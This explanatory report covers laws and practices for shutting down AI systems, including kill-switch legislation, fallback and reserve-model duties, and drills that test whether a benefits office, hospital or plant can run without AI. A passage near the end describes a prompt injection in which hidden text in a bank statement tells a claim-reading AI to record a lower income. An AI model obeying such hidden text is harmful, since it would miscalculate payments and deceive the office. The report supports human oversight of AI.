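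Voluntary guidance goes further than most statutes. Perez notes that the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, calls for mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate AI systems to be "in place and applied". The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are weaker on this point. They provide for delaying a model's development or release, but contain nothing on stopping a model that customers already use. Even a development pause can be partial. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's critical level of hacking ability, so it paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and continued the rest.

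### Coordination, evidence and restarting

None of the forty sets of rules fully covers how several companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, and when the system may run again.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring coordination, but it mostly sets out whom to notify. A deployer must tell the provider and the authority, and a provider that corrects a system must tell its distributors and customers. Nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. If an agent runs on one company's computers and its model on another's, the two companies have no duty to agree on who acts first.

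Companies sometimes cooperate without a law requiring it. When the Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together to contain it. A participant later said the group could not force its members to do anything, because they would have left. Perez considers such goodwill too fragile to rely on when several companies in different countries run an AI system together.

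Rules on preserving evidence are incomplete. China's 2026 measures require a provider that limits or stops a service because of a major security threat to keep the relevant records. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a developer under an order to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the government would then check. These provisions would help investigators, but a hospital also needs its own list of unfinished tasks, which the developer may not have.

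The bill sets no conditions for restarting a model and no expiry date for orders. Perez proposes that each emergency order state its reasons, expire after a short period unless the government justifies renewing it, and name who may certify that the model is fit to return to use. A hospital could then plan for a stop of, say, ten days instead of an unknown length.

### Keeping the service going

Article 15 of the EU AI Act allows backup plans but doesn't require them. It provides that a high-risk system "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans. A provider could satisfy the article with a second copy of the same software, which wouldn't help if the model were faulty or withdrawn.

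The AI Kill Switch Act lists measures that the Secretary must consider when writing the rules, including moving work that depends on a model to a backup or to an older version of the same model. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Because the Secretary only has to consider the listed measures, the department could require developers to prepare a fallback or leave that requirement out.

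An early version of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time. Each year, operators would also have had to review and test a plan for continuing "without the use of the artificial intelligence system". Legislators removed both duties. The enacted version requires only a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework such as NIST's, and the operator may write the policy after the AI is running. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the change as a softening from a shutdown duty to a policy requirement.

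Financial rules come closer to protecting the service. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to plan how to leave technology suppliers that support critical functions. British impact tolerances limit the disruption to a service, whichever part of it fails. But a bank could probably meet either requirement by replacing one AI model with another. That would not help if a court banned the function or a flaw affected every model on the market.

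### A duty to provide a minimum service

Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain essential services when their AI is interrupted. Their output could fall, but only to a defined minimum that still let them sort patients by urgency, authorise payments or keep water flowing. Each sector would have its own rules. The authority that can order a stop would need a similar plan, so that it didn't depend on the AI it was switching off.

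American rules for hospitals, power companies and banks already cover emergency operations and recovery, but Perez found none that requires them to be able to deliver their services without AI. This gap matters for a hospital that has a good plan for restoring its computers but no plan for when the computers work and one of their AI models must not be used.

The size of the duty depends on how regulators define the minimum. Suppose a hospital has 400 patients and a manual sepsis check takes five minutes. Checking everyone every four hours would mean 2,400 checks, or 200 hours of work a day, which would occupy 25 nurses on eight-hour shifts. Checking every 15 minutes, as the software does, would take 400 nurses. Nurses already take some of these measurements on their rounds, so the four-hour standard would add less than 200 hours of work. A regulator that set the minimum at the software's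 normal performance would in effect forbid the hospital from switching the software off.

### A duty to keep a safer model ready

Another proposal would require each AI provider to keep available an older or weaker model that it has better reason to trust, and to be able to move customers to it quickly. The legal precedent is the requirement that hospitals have backup power.

Suppose a provider receives credible reports that its newest model is helping to attack computer networks, and a bank is using the same model to defend its own. The provider tells the bank it is switching to an older model, sends the bank's requests to that model and adapts the instructions to suit it. Because the bank's defences are now weaker, both companies watch more closely for attacks and the bank calls in human specialists. The two companies agreed and tested these steps beforehand. Once the provider has found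 and fixed the fault, it switches the bank back to the newer model.

The argument for making this compulsory is that the market may supply too little of it. A provider earns money while a risky model runs, but much of the damage from a disaster would fall on people who are not its customers. If a substitute were available, the provider would also be more willing to stop the model, since its customers would lose less.

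Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5 for many users in June 2026, though no law required a substitute. But a reserve model from the same provider would not help if an order covered the whole company, and it could share a flaw with the model it replaces. The provider also needs enough computing capacity for everyone who switches at once. Customers should choose in advance whether they want the substitute or an error message.

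One proposed duty is to keep a reserve model, which can preserve most of a service's speed when one model is faulty. The other is to maintain a minimum service without AI, which still works when no model is available. A hospital with both would need to use its slower manual methods less often than one without a reserve model.

### Cost, mistakes and political misuse

Opponents of a duty to keep a fallback can point to its cost. After the British air traffic failure, the regulator's panel agreed that hiring some 200 people as a manual reserve was not worthwhile. The duty makes most sense where an institution would save money by having no fallback but its customers would bear the consequences.

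Suppose a fallback costs a bank €2 million a year, and the bank expects to lose its AI once in 20 years. Without the fallback, the interruption would cost the bank €10 million and its customers €50 million, which averages €0.5 million a year for the bank and €2.5 million for its customers. The bank would not buy the fallback to prevent its own losses alone, although the fallback would save the bank and its customers more than it costs. If the interruption came only once in 50 years, their combined loss would average €1.2 million a year, less than the cost of the fallback. Regulators have little evidence on how often such interruptions will happen, so they would do better to start with services where even a rare failure could kill people.

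The power to stop AI also puts customers at risk. *First Take*, a note on the AI Kill Switch Act by the consultancy Gartner, warns that an order against one provider would instantly break any agent built to work only with that provider's model. It advises companies to build systems that can change models. Dan Zolnikov, the Montana senator behind the Right to Compute Act, objects to regulation more broadly. He told a reporter that most states were acting out of "fear-mongering" and being unfair to business.

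A government can also stop the wrong system, or stop the right one for too long. The review procedure in the AI Kill Switch Act favours stopping a system quickly, which is sensible when the system is causing deaths. This is harder to defend when the supposed incident is a concealed capability that has harmed nobody and that the developer disputes. Faster review of orders that affect hospitals or payments would reduce the harm from a mistake without delaying the stop.

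Political misuse is a realistic worry. The federal government has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in two separate decisions. A federal court found one to be unconstitutional retaliation, though an appeals court upheld the other. An official with a kill switch could threaten a company in the same way, and if the company's customers couldn't do without its model, the official would hardly need to use the switch. Montana's law offers some protection by letting state and local government restrict computing only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, but it doesn't bind the federal government.

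A government with no specific legal power to stop an AI system can still use other powers that fit the problem badly, as it did with export controls in June, so leaving the power out of the law doesn't remove the danger. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least define the grounds for an order, require a report to Congress and allow the Secretary to suspend a single pattern of use. But the Secretary could act only after an incident, so a government that feared a future attack might still turn to export controls.

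## How can an institution find out whether it can still switch its AI off?

An institution can find out by withdrawing an AI function from a small part of its work, measuring how people manage without it, and then trying a larger part. Few institutions seem to do this. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people in these and related fields, and 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*. Some respondents may have colleagues who know more, so the poll can't show exactly how many organisations are unprepared.

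Suppose a benefits office uses AI to read claims, flag possible fraud and draft letters. It receives 600 claims a day, of which 120 are urgent because the household has no money for food or is about to lose its home. Each of its 60 caseworkers can decide 11 claims a day with AI, so the office can handle 660. Its managers want to know whether they could switch off the AI that reads claims.

### What depends on the claim reader

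The managers begin by listing each AI function, everyone and everything that uses its output, and a fallback.

| AI function | Who or what uses the output | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Reading claims | Caseworkers, the fraud model, the letter drafter, call-centre staff, the spending forecast | Caseworkers read the forms and bank statements |
| Flagging possible fraud | Investigators | Fixed rules and a random sample of claims |
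| Drafting letters | Caseworkers, claimants | Standard letters that caseworkers fill in |

The office could switch off the fraud flags tomorrow, because only investigators use them. Switching off the claim reader would cut off the data that the fraud model and the letter drafter use. The fraud model might then treat a missing income as zero and flag hundreds of honest people. To prevent this, caseworkers would have to type in the figures that the other two functions need.

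In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) proposes a method for financial firms that starts with a similar list. Shelby warns that AI often arrives inside a purchased product or through a project team, without anyone adding it to the firm's records. The benefits office should therefore check its contracts and also ask call-centre staff and forecasters what AI they use.

### Ranking services and counting the fallback

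The managers then rank the services that must continue. Payments on approved claims come first, and they don't need AI. Urgent new claims come second, followed by routine claims and then fraud investigations.

Shelby proposes rating each AI function on how critical its service is and how easily the institution could do without the AI. A function is "substitutable" if another model or supplier could take over, "degradable" if a slower method such as manual work would do, and "irreducible" if there is no workable fallback. A critical service that relies on an irreducible function needs the most attention. Shelby illustrates the method with invented examples and has no results from real firms, but managers have to state what they would use instead of the AI in order to rate a function.

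The claim reader looks degradable, because caseworkers used to read claims themselves. Shelby calls such a fallback "fictional" if nobody has kept it staffed and practised. On paper, 60 caseworkers could decide 240 claims a day, at four each, but only 36 have read a claim without AI in the last three months. In a trial, those 36 manage four a day and the other 24 manage two, for a total of 192, which is enough for the 120 urgent claims and 72 routine ones.

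The office can pick out the urgent claims by asking on its form whether the household has money for food this week. A clerk who spends half a minute on each claim can then sort all 600 in five hours.

### Who may order the stop

The duty manager may stop the claim reader for one working day without asking anyone. A longer stop needs the director's approval, because it delays thousands of claims.

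Each day, staff re-read 50 randomly chosen claims. The AI normally gets an amount wrong in about one of them, and the duty manager stops it if it gets five or more wrong. Shelby recommends setting such limits in advance. The daily check could also reveal a change the provider made without notice, even if the office can't see inside the model.

Perez notes that railways fine people who use an emergency control without reasonable cause. The benefits office would probably do better not to punish honest mistakes. A needless half-day stop delays about 200 claims, but a manager who fears blame may let the AI miscalculate payments for a week.

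### Withdrawing in stages

Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends trying every change on a small part of a system first. In the benefits office, one team of six reads claims by hand for a week while the other 54 caseworkers keep the AI. Even if the team is out of practice, the office can decide 606 claims a day, enough to keep up. For the next two days, three teams work by hand and the backlog grows by about 80 claims a day. Finally, everyone works by hand for a day. This delays another 408 claims, which take about seven working days to clear.

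The managers decide beforehand to stop the withdrawal and restore the AI if any urgent claim is still undecided at the end of the day, if the backlog passes 600, or if a second reader finds too many wrong decisions. The AI keeps running in silent mode during the withdrawal so that the managers can restore its output quickly. If the AI is already harming claimants, the office skips the early stages and withdraws it from everyone at once.

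### Conditions for return

After a real fault, someone has to find and fix the cause before the AI returns. The office then tests the claim reader on 200 old claims with known correct answers, and it has to read them at least as accurately as before. It then runs in silent mode for two days before returning to routine claims, and a few days later to urgent ones. The manager responsible for the backlog will want it back early, so someone else should approve the return.

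The office also has to check the claims the AI read before the stop. If the AI had been misreading bank statements for three days, up to 1,800 households may have received the wrong payment or a misleading letter.

### Five measures

The trial gives the managers figures that they can compare from one year to the next.

| Measure | Definition | Result in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | Time from the order until the function no longer affects any decision, payment or letter | 50 minutes |
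| Time at minimum service before harm | How long the fallback can run before postponed work harms someone | 11 working days |
| Fallback ratio | Cases that staff can handle without the AI in a day, divided by urgent cases that arrive in a day | 192 / 120 = 1.6 |
| Recent practice | Share of staff who have done the task unaided in the last quarter | 36 / 60 = 60% |
| Time to clear the backlog | Time from the function's return until no postponed work remains | 34 working days after a five-day stop |

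The software stopped reading claims four minutes after the order, but letters based on its last batch kept printing for another 46 minutes. An office that timed only the software would have recorded a shutdown time of four minutes instead of 50.

The figure of eleven days is based on the assumption that a routine claimant can wait ten working days for money before falling behind on rent. Each day 480 routine claims arrive, and staff can decide 72 without the AI. On the twelfth day they would still be deciding claims from the second day, which would already have waited ten days. If the AI returned by the end of the eleventh day, everyone would get a decision in time.

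If the fallback ratio were below 1, some urgent claims would have to wait however well staff ordered the work. At 1.6, the office could lose more than a third of its manual capacity to illness and still decide every urgent claim. The last measure is the worst result here, because the office has so little spare capacity that a one-week stop would affect claimants for nearly seven weeks afterwards.

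### Switching things off on purpose

Software companies deliberately break parts of their own systems to find out what depends on them. *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my* (Ross and Rensin, 2017) describes a set of Google servers meant only for testing, whose support team had a full business day to respond to a fault. Other teams gradually began relying on the servers for important services, and a few hours of downtime caused widespread alarm. Google then began to block access to the servers for several hours every quarter, after a warning and with a short list of exemptions. Its engineers can quickly end the exercise if it causes a major problem. Afterwards, they list the services that were using the servers improperly and help the owners move those services off them.

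Google's *Emergency Response* describes another test, in which engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to look for hidden dependencies. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company couldn't reach key systems. The engineers abandoned the test, but their method of reversing the block failed because they had never tried it. They restored access within an hour by another method that they had already tested. Google now requires engineers to test the reversal thoroughly before any exercise on that scale. The benefits office should likewise practise restoring the claim reader for one team before withdrawing it from all ten.

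Technology companies still run such tests. Meta (2026) reports that it regularly practises moving traffic out of a whole region, and that it uses software to check that no recovery tool depends on the system it is meant to recover. These companies can often undo a failed test within an hour, but a benefits office may not learn for weeks that a tired caseworker refused a valid claim during a test.

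### Drills without warning

Staff can prepare for an announced test, so safety officials also run drills without warning. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) describes drills in which actors went to 49 New York emergency departments and reported symptoms and travel histories that suggested measles or MERS, a dangerous lung infection. At most two employees at each hospital knew about the visit. Staff were supposed to give the patient a mask and a separate room. They did both in 74 of 95 drills (78%), but 19 of the hospitals (39%) failed at least once.

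The drills suggest that a likely reason for the failures was not asking about recent travel. Staff masked and isolated the patient in 88% of drills when they asked, compared with 21% when they didn't. The median time to isolation was 8.5 minutes, but the slowest took 57. Foote and colleagues ended a drill and counted it as a failure if the actor had waited more than half an hour without an initial assessment. They did not record how busy each department was, so some failures may have happened because a department was unusually busy that day. NYC Health + Hospitals has since launched a voluntary version of the drills for avian flu.

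Unannounced drills can reveal faults that don't show in a written plan. The US offshore safety regulator, BSEE, ran 28 simulated oil spills in 2018 and 2019 and summarised them in *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercises* (2020). Some members of the response teams let the emergency call go to voicemail because they took the unfamiliar number for spam. During a simulated power cut, one operator could not use its underwater robot to work the blowout preventer, the equipment that seals a well. BSEE recommended separate backup power for such robots. The summary doesn't give the number of operators that had each problem, so it isn't clear how common these problems are.

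The government penalised BP after it failed two surprise exercises at a Maryland fuel terminal because it could not contain a small spill in the time allowed, according to Grist's *BP fined after it fails surprise spill containment inspection*. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 019/26* (2026) kept such exercises compulsory for fiscal year 2026.

The benefits office could hold its own surprise drill once a year. At nine one morning, the claim reader's output disappears from every screen, and only the director and one technician know why. Observers record when each team learns of the stop, whether it finds the standard letters, and how long the first urgent claim takes. The technician restores the AI if any urgent claim is still unread at noon.

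### Proof of human control in chemical plants

An AI safety proposal for the chemical industry would require plants to prove, before AI becomes the normal operator, that people can still run them. AI has already controlled part of a chemical plant for 35 days, in a field test by the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR. But in most plants AI only advises operators or adjusts settings, and separate safety systems shut the equipment down if pressure or temperature goes too high.

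Under the proposal, a plant would have to show that its staff could run a unit for 72 hours without AI, within agreed error limits. Operators could decide to switch the AI off without waiting for specialists if sensor data looked wrong or the process was nearing an automatic shutdown. The plant would set a target time for reaching stable manual control, perhaps 30 minutes, and test it in a simulator or a controlled drill. When the AI was switched back on, it would at first only advise while people kept running the unit.

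The 72-hour and 30-minute figures are suggestions that aren't based on plant data. Unlike a hospital or benefits office, many plants could also shut down for three days and lose only money. But shutting down and restarting a chemical unit is skilled and dangerous work, so operators would need regular practice even if nobody expected them to run the unit by hand for 72 hours. The requirement to demonstrate manual control seems sound, and regulators could set the hours separately for each process.

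### Switching AI off at random

A drill covers one day, which may be unusually quiet. If an institution instead switches its AI off on randomly chosen shifts over several months, quiet and busy days should even out, and nobody can pick only the easy shifts.

Five British hospital organisations switched AI prioritisation of chest X-rays on or off at random each day between July 2023 and December 2024, in a trial of 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*. The median wait for a radiologist's report was 34 hours with prioritisation and 47 without. Among the 558 patients diagnosed with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could be due to chance (University Hospitals Birmingham, *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*).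 Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* that hospitals should not use AI to reorder X-rays in this setting.

The hospitals could therefore have switched off the sorting function without delaying these patients' diagnoses much. The result doesn't apply to an emergency department, where 13 hours can matter a great deal. It also doesn't show what would happen after years of constant use, because the random days without sorting kept radiologists used to an unsorted queue.

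In the benefits office, the managers could pick one of the ten teams at random each morning to read claims by hand. As in the first stage of the withdrawal, this creates no backlog, although it uses most of the spare capacity. In a quarter with 60 working days, each team would practise for about six days. The managers should also assign claims to teams at random and count those left for the next day. Otherwise staff may save the hardest claims for the AI, as METR's software developers did.

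Suppose an office's 60 caseworkers each average 11 claims a day with AI and four without it in the first year, then 13 and three in the second. The gap has grown from seven claims to ten, but two of those three extra claims come from faster work with AI, which doesn't reduce the office's ability to work without it. The fall from four to three is the warning sign, because it cuts the office's manual capacity from 240 claims a day to 180. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) treats rising output with AI combined with weakening unaided performance as a sign that fallback capacity is eroding.

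Employers can randomise access to AI on a large scale. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports an experiment with Microsoft's office assistant covering more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms. The experiment measured the effect of giving people a new tool. Taking away an established one may be more disruptive because its users have given up their old methods.

Random withdrawal is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the AI helps, or when losing it for a day does little harm. A hospital can't ethically do this with a sepsis model that clearly saves lives. The X-ray trial limited the risk by withdrawing only the AI's sorting of X-rays. On "off" days, radiologists still had the AI's help when they reviewed an image, according to the trial's ISRCTN registry entry.

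An institution can also test its staff without withholding the AI's help. A caseworker reads the claim and records a decision, then sees the AI's version and corrects any mistake before the office pays. This takes longer, but it measures unaided accuracy without leaving a claimant worse off. Nurses could practise on past sepsis cases, where a delay harms nobody.

### When people are the worse fallback

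Drills and manual work can hurt people. The benefits office delays 408 claims on each day that everyone works by hand. If caseworkers get 5% of decisions wrong without AI and 2% with it, about six more of the 192 households that get a decision that day will get a wrong one. The same difference in error rates at a hospital could kill patients. These harms are a good reason to keep full-scale drills rare, and they also raise doubts about relying on people as the main fallback.

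A weaker AI model may be a better fallback. If an older model that reads claims lets each caseworker decide nine a day, the office can handle 540 a day, and its backlog grows by 60 a day instead of 408. The office can also test that model on real claims every week with much less disruption.

But the older model may share the new one's flaw. If a claimant hides text in a bank statement that instructs the AI to record a lower income, both models may do so. To check for shared flaws, the office can give both models the same 1,000 old claims. If each misreads 50 and their errors are unrelated, they should have only two or three errors in common. Some overlap beyond that is normal, because a blurred document is hard for any reader, but if they share 30 errors, the older model is a poor fallback for those kinds of claim.

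The office is less likely to lose both models at once if it buys the second from another company, but the two companies may rely on the same supplier. Oh and colleagues note that in November 2025 an outage at Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many other companies, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world.

The office therefore still needs practised caseworkers for days when it can't use any model, but it doesn't need all 60 to stay in practice. Thirty could decide the 120 urgent claims, and 40 would leave a margin for illness and holidays. The office has 36 now, so four more would be enough.
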